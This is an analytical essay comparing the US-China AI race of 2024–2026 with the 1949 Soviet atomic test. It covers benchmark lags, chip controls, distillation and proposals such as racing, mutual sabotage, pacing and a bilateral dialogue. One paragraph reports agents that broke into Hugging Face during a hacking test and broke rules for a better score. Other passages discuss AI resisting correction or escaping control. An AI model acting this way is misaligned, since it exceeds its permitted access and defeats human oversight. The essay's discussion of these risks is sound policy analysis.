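Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published their joint test a week later, before the company had made the parameters public. Americans could not have examined a Soviet bomb this way in 1949, and the Soviet government hid its test. Chinese companies advertise their results to win customers, though they sometimes overstate them. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

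These advantages apply only to models that companies release. Epoch notes that leading American laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so its index probably understates the American lead. A Chinese company or government laboratory could also withhold its best model, making the lead look larger than it was. Open release is a business decision, and if Chinese companies stopped publishing parameters, outsiders would lose much of their best evidence.

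Unlike the Soviet test, an unreleased model leaves no debris for aircraft to collect. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that there will probably be no equivalent of the 1949 air filters for detecting the first artificial superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, also lists the difficulty of detecting AI among the main differences between the two technologies.

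There may also be no single event to detect. A bomb either explodes or fails, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, people will recognise superintelligence gradually, after a period of argument. Truman doubted the Soviet bomb for years even though American laboratories had radioactive samples, so an argument over AI test scores would probably last longer. Analysts would have to judge a secret project from chip purchases, data centre construction, electricity use and spies, much as their predecessors judged the Soviet programme from its supplies of uranium and calcium.

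The two countries' strength in AI is also hard to compare. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so rivals may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win a war. Soviet bombs were hard to count too, but American officials agreed on what a bomb was.

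The United States has no monopoly in AI to lose, so no particular date will mark the end of its lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She observes that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Some officials in 1950 similarly talked of decline while the American stock of atomic bombs was growing faster than ever.

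### Use, price and military value

Test scores measure what a model can do, but a country's strength depends on how people use it. In 1951 the Soviet Union had more atomic bombs than it could have dropped, and China may similarly have more AI capability than its military can use. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is 3 to 12 months behind the United States. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation (2026), Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but high energy use and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely.

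Chinese models may be in a stronger commercial position than their scores suggest, because they are cheap. The same report found them up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Measured by the valuable work their models can do, Chinese companies became much more competitive in eighteen months, although their lag in months hardly changed.

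A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking ability. For defenders, the shortening of the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months matters more than which country is ahead.

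### How much do chip controls slow China?

American-led restrictions stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In the 1940s analysts wrongly expected shortages of ore and equipment to delay the Soviet bomb. Anyone who estimates China's progress from its supply of chips could make the same mistake.

Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi used about one eighty-sixth as much computing power and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much as Kimi and scored 150. Epoch marks both American figures as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference. An analyst who knew only how little computing power Moonshot had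 used would probably have expected a lag of much more than six months.

Chips still matter, because companies need them to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. A shortage may restrict how many people can use Chinese models more than it delays the models. The Soviet ore shortage similarly limited the number of bombs more than it delayed the first one.

Official export figures would also miss much of the computing power that Chinese companies use. These companies can rent chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, use smuggled chips or buy from domestic suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, describes DeepSeek moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and adapting its software to run on them. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench figures, thinks such workarounds could weaken the effect of the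 American restrictions.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, further complicates the estimates. It saves much of the cost of discovering how to produce those answers. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI and two other American security agencies said on 8 September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny depending on it. Before the 1949 test, American analysts assumed that espionage was not helping the Soviet programme, an error their successors have avoided. If distillation explains much of China's progress, low training compute does not prove that Chinese developers are more efficient, and their models might fall behind if American companies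 stopped it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. This is plausible, because American companies restrict the hacking help their public models will give, which leaves less to copy. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall, which is evidence against this explanation.

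The best evidence that the controls have an effect comes from the autumn of 2026, when the Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region then had spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers had been using a good deal of it. Citing Reuters, it adds that Z.ai had postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if the curbs on distillation also work.

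By then the leading American model scored 65 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This gap cannot show how well the controls work, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index in ways that lowered Chinese scores, and the American companies had released better models. The estimates by Epoch, AISI and CAISI cannot show this either, because they measure how far behind Chinese models are, not how far behind they would be if China could buy any chip it wanted.

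### Which way the estimates have been wrong

DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors in January 2025 because many had overestimated the American lead, as the CIA had before 1949. Later errors have more often exaggerated China's progress. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro implied a lag of two months, but CAISI measured eight. Kimi K3 ranked third in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July 2026, which made China look almost level with the United States, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.

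The longer series do not show a steady trend. Epoch estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, though the earlier estimate covered a longer period. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch's October figure is near the top of AISI's 2026 range. Because the two organisations used different tests, this does not prove that the gap had widened again.

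All of these figures describe existing models, whereas the CIA was forecasting the date of a future event. The suggestion that China will fall nine months behind is closer to the CIA's forecast, because it assumes that cutting off supplies will work. It will be easier to check than the CIA's was if Chinese companies keep releasing their models.

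## Proposals for meeting a narrowing AI lead, 2024–2026

By most tests, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Since 2024 people in and around Washington have proposed building faster, threatening to sabotage rival projects, slowing down, and negotiating with Beijing. All of these ideas have counterparts from 1945 to 1950, although the people proposing them more often compare AI with the Manhattan Project or the later Cold War.

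### A lead to spend on safety

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and thought the first country to come through it would dominate the others. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

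He also thought this advantage would defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could build interceptors faster than an enemy could build missiles. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon, the theorist of preventive war, argues instead that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

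Much of the debate depends on whether nuclear weapons would still work as a deterrent after one side builds superintelligence. York could argue that the United States would have survived coming second with the hydrogen bomb because it had over a thousand fission bombs. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons today. Coming second to superintelligence by a few months would be a setback if those weapons still deter, but it could be a disaster if they do not.

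Aschenbrenner wanted the lead for safety as well as for power. He thought that developers might have to stop for about six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems, and that only a country well ahead could do so without losing its lead. He called two years a healthy lead and said that two months would leave no margin. The present American lead is four to eight months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace during a six-month pause, the United States would end it somewhere between two months ahead and two months behind. Chinese developers might slow down too, since some of them train their models on the output of American ones.

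In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a treaty would be "fanciful" while the race was close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on its spread.

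The nearest equivalent to Aschenbrenner's proposal is Churchill's call in 1948 for a settlement with Moscow during the monopoly. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear history in support, saying that the United States led, offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and obtained a system that limited the spread of weapons. The years of monopoly are evidence against him, because the Soviet Union refused the most generous American offer, the Baruch Plan, when only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by which time it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner could reply that thirteen bombs in 1947 did not guarantee victory, but his proposal would then depend on a degree of dominance that the United States has never had over a rival great power.

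### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, recommended that the government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks.

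A government with a shrinking lead is in a position closer to Truman's in October 1949, when Strauss asked for a "quantum jump" to stay ahead. The Manhattan Project is a weaker comparison, because when it began the United States had no bomb and feared that Germany would build one first. Strauss also appealed to the Manhattan Project, as a measure of the effort he wanted.

The Super was an easier goal to define than AGI. Truman asked the AEC to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was possible, and the Mike test showed in 1952 that it was. Physicists could also calculate in advance how much damage a successful bomb would do. There is no agreed test for whether a country has "acquired" AGI, and nobody can say what that country would then be able to do. A programme to acquire AGI would therefore have no obvious stopping point, and its supporters could always describe the next model as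 the decisive one.

The commission's proposal also raises the question of who would do the work. The AEC owned the American bombs and the plants that made them, so Truman could start the hydrogen-bomb programme with an order. By contrast, AI companies own their laboratories and models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that several private "AI Manhattan Projects" aiming at superintelligence were already under way. A government programme would have to take over these projects, pay for them or compete with them for scientists and chips. Taking them over or paying for them might add little speed, but it could improve security against theft, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent problem.

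The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, says the commission found that the United States still had a large advantage in computing power, mainly because of its export restrictions. It also found that the Chinese armed forces were trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese companies had used them remotely in countries such as Malaysia.

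### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, who runs a research organisation on AI safety, wrote his paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran a company that supplied training data for AI. They thought an open race for dominance would endanger every country, because the winner would have its rivals at its mercy, and everyone would suffer if it lost control of its AI. They expected threatened states to sabotage the leading project, and thought that fear of sabotage could stop any state from trying to get far ahead.

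Hendrycks and colleagues called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommended that governments say clearly what would provoke each response, allow some inspection of data centres and build them far from cities.

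*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is among the few papers in this debate that refer directly to the years of the atomic monopoly. It says that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, which is too simple, because he proposed an ultimatum. It also mentions that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This restraint towards a much weaker country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons casts doubt on the credibility of threats against a country that can.

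A closer precedent is the abandoned 1948 plan to contaminate the Bitterfeld calcium. Like the milder forms of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, it was secret and would have damaged a rival's project without killing anyone. Nobody could have sabotaged the main Soviet reactor, because American intelligence did not know it was running. Large data centres are easier to find than a reactor hidden in the Urals, but finding one does not reveal how good the model inside it is. A developer can also keep copies of a finished model elsewhere.

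A simple calculation shows what leaders would have to believe before they carried out such a threat. Let q be the chance that a rival's project will give it lasting dominance, H the harm that this would do, s the chance that sabotage would stop the project, r the chance that sabotage would lead to war, and W the harm from that war. Sabotage is worth the risk only if

s × q × H > r × W.

Suppose leaders think living under a rival's dominance would be half as bad as a war, and that sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of working. If they put the chance of dominance at 10 per cent, they should accept at most a 2 per cent risk of war. If they put it at 80 per cent, they should accept up to 16 per cent.

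The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest early, when policymakers may still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect. It becomes stronger once a rival's AI is visibly improving itself, but by then there may be little time left to act. The main difference from nuclear deterrence is that sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, on the basis of a forecast, whereas a country can retaliate after a missile attack, which is unmistakable. This makes sabotage closer to preventive war than to deterrence.

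Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Rendall and colleagues also find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to stop the balance from shifting. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

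Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined preventive attack in a 2025 working paper for RAND, an American research institute. They judged a war over AGI unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The American record fits both judgements. Groves, Anderson and Ofstie wanted to protect a monopoly or a lead that the United States already had, and neither Truman nor Eisenhower agreed to fight for it. A state that already had AGI would know the technology was real and have more reason to expect to win, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AGI would risk nuclear war over something that did not yet exist. The present American lead of a few months is not an AGI monopoly, so neither the United States nor China has one to preserve.

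Besides threats, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended making advanced chips at home, protecting the parameters of the best models from theft, and tracking AI chips as governments track uranium. They write that countries that secured uranium could enforce rules and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But in the 1940s the United States and Britain controlled most of the good ore outside the Soviet Union and still failed to stop the first Soviet bomb. Chip controls may work better against terrorists, who cannot build their own chip factories, than against China.

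### Is the race self-defeating?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made the main case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the usual reason to race, that superintelligence would give one country decisive power, is also the best reason not to. Rivals would have good grounds to attack that country before it succeeded, its developers would have good grounds to neglect safety, and whoever controlled the result could overthrow democracy at home. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides would prefer to hold back but each will do so only if it trusts the other.

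An example with invented numbers shows why this differs from an ordinary arms race. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing it 0 and mutual restraint 0.6. If either country races, there is a chance d that people lose control of the AI, which subtracts 3 from each country's result. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average result for one country.

| What the two countries do | d = 5 per cent | d = 20 per cent |
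|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.33 | −0.20 |

At 5 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. At 20 per cent, racing is better only if the rival races, so neither country has a reason to start if each is confident that the other will hold back. With these numbers, the threshold between the two cases is 10 per cent.

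The hydrogen bomb belongs in the first column, or to the left of it. Nobody feared that a finished bomb would act against its makers, so a country that built one alone took little extra risk. In that situation one country's restraint does not lead the other to hold back, which fits Sakharov's belief that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did. The case for restraint in AI is stronger than the GAC's was, but only if the danger of losing control is substantial and leaders in both countries think so. Even if that danger is 20 per cent, a country that expects its rival to race should race too.

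As evidence that the danger is real, Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of AI that seeks power emerging by 2043. The incident shows that current systems break rules to get a better score and that a leading company did not prevent it, but neither the incident nor the survey shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

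The nearest equivalent in the 1950s is the Bravo test, whose power surprised its designers. The physicists could measure the result, correct their calculations and try again, but there might be no second attempt with an AI that resisted correction.

Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then frighten China into accepting American terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. They also object to his assumption that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, because they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. This last objection is the most damaging, because a lead improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down, and a government that has promised to win has little reason to do so.

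Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing at all. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence has been promoted almost entirely by American actors, and they suspect that technology companies exaggerate the threat for their own benefit. But poor evidence for a rival's programme does not show that there is none. Lawrence and Alvarez had no evidence for the Soviet Super project they warned of in 1949, yet a Soviet group was working on one, and China would have reasons to keep a programme quiet. Rendall and colleagues' more useful warning is that American talk of a race could cause China to start one.

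Some writers want the United States to put its effort into making AI safe and to share what it learns, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Their precedent is the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also mention proposals, similar to the Baruch Plan, to concentrate advanced AI research in one international body, and expect these to meet some of the same obstacles. They do not discuss the Soviet test of 1949 or the reaction to it.

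### Slowing down

By September 2026 some of the people building the most advanced models were calling for a slower pace. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having the companies coordinate their pace, and then having countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

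Using evaluators delays American companies only slightly. If the companies agree among themselves to slow down, they give up part of their lead over China. They can slow down without falling behind only under an agreement that includes China. Nobody can say how much of the lead they could safely give up until someone in Washington can answer Qian's question about how large a lead is enough.

President Trump rejected new restrictions for this reason. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could hardly expect to keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control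 of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

The GAC's advice of October 1949 is the obvious counterpart to voluntary pacing, since scientists who understood the technology recommended holding back while the United States was ahead. But the GAC represented no commercial interests, and Truman could decide for the whole country, whereas Amodei can decide only for Anthropic. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to other American companies long before the United States lost its lead as a result, so voluntary pacing depends on trust between competitors at home as well as abroad.

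An international agreement would also be harder to check than the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949. Instruments could detect a hydrogen-bomb test from thousands of miles away, but none can detect a training run at that distance. Inspectors could count chips and measure data centres' electricity use. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which would make such checks useless. The checks might still be enough for a pause of a few years.

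The politics has also changed since 1950, when most Americans supported building the hydrogen bomb. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs as much as superintelligence, so the poll does not show support for a pause.

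### What the American government is doing

The Trump administration has not started a crash programme. It has left development to the companies, promised to remove regulations that slow them down and tried to keep the best chips out of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads its dealings with Beijing, said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Even so, the United States allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier chip, under licence. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington is not racing consistently. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Bessent said that China had ordered few of these chips because it was trying to develop its own, and that he thought China was probably many years behind.

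In mid-November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Bessent and members of Congress had already accused the department of doing too little. Pressure grew after 29 October, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised. Lau and colleagues describe both parties pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

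The Fuchs case similarly helped bring about Truman's order of March 1950, but Fuchs had confessed, while the accusation against the executive was unproven. Truman's order was also for a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build, whereas the chip rule dealt with a route that Chinese companies were known to be using.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This problem had no equivalent in 1950, when American businesses could not buy Soviet bombs. The chairmen compared the models with telephone equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. The companies they examined include Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models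 in customer support, and Anysphere, which built the main model of its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to encourage competitive American open-weight models. These proposals treat the lead as a matter of market share, where China may be stronger than it is on tests. They would do little about the danger that worries Aschenbrenner, because banning Chinese models in America does not slow Chinese research. American open-weight models could even speed up that research, because Chinese developers could download them too.

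### The dialogue with China

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical except that China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

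On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

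Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Reuters and Bloomberg accounts of Bessent's remarks do not describe a separate session of the dialogue. The Bloomberg account, published in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, adds that Trump said both leaders wanted regulation. At the same summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

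An unwritten agreement about military decisions is easy to make but hard to enforce, because it does not define which actions count as major and neither country could check whether an officer had really decided or had only approved a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders might come to rely on the machines under pressure.

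Even so, the two countries have gone further than Washington and Moscow did in 1949–50. Truman never tried the secret approach to Moscow that Dean and Strauss proposed. Journalists compare the new channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow, a teletype link for written messages that opened in 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test and a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

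Whether the incident channel works will depend on what each side is willing to admit. The Soviet Union hid its first test because it feared an American attack. A Chinese or American laboratory that lost control of an AI system would have similar reasons for silence, since a warning would reveal the system's capabilities and the failure to contain it. But an escaped AI could harm the other country within hours, unlike a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, so both governments have more to gain from a warning than Truman and Stalin would have had. Washington and Beijing have not yet said how serious an incident would have to be before either must report it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
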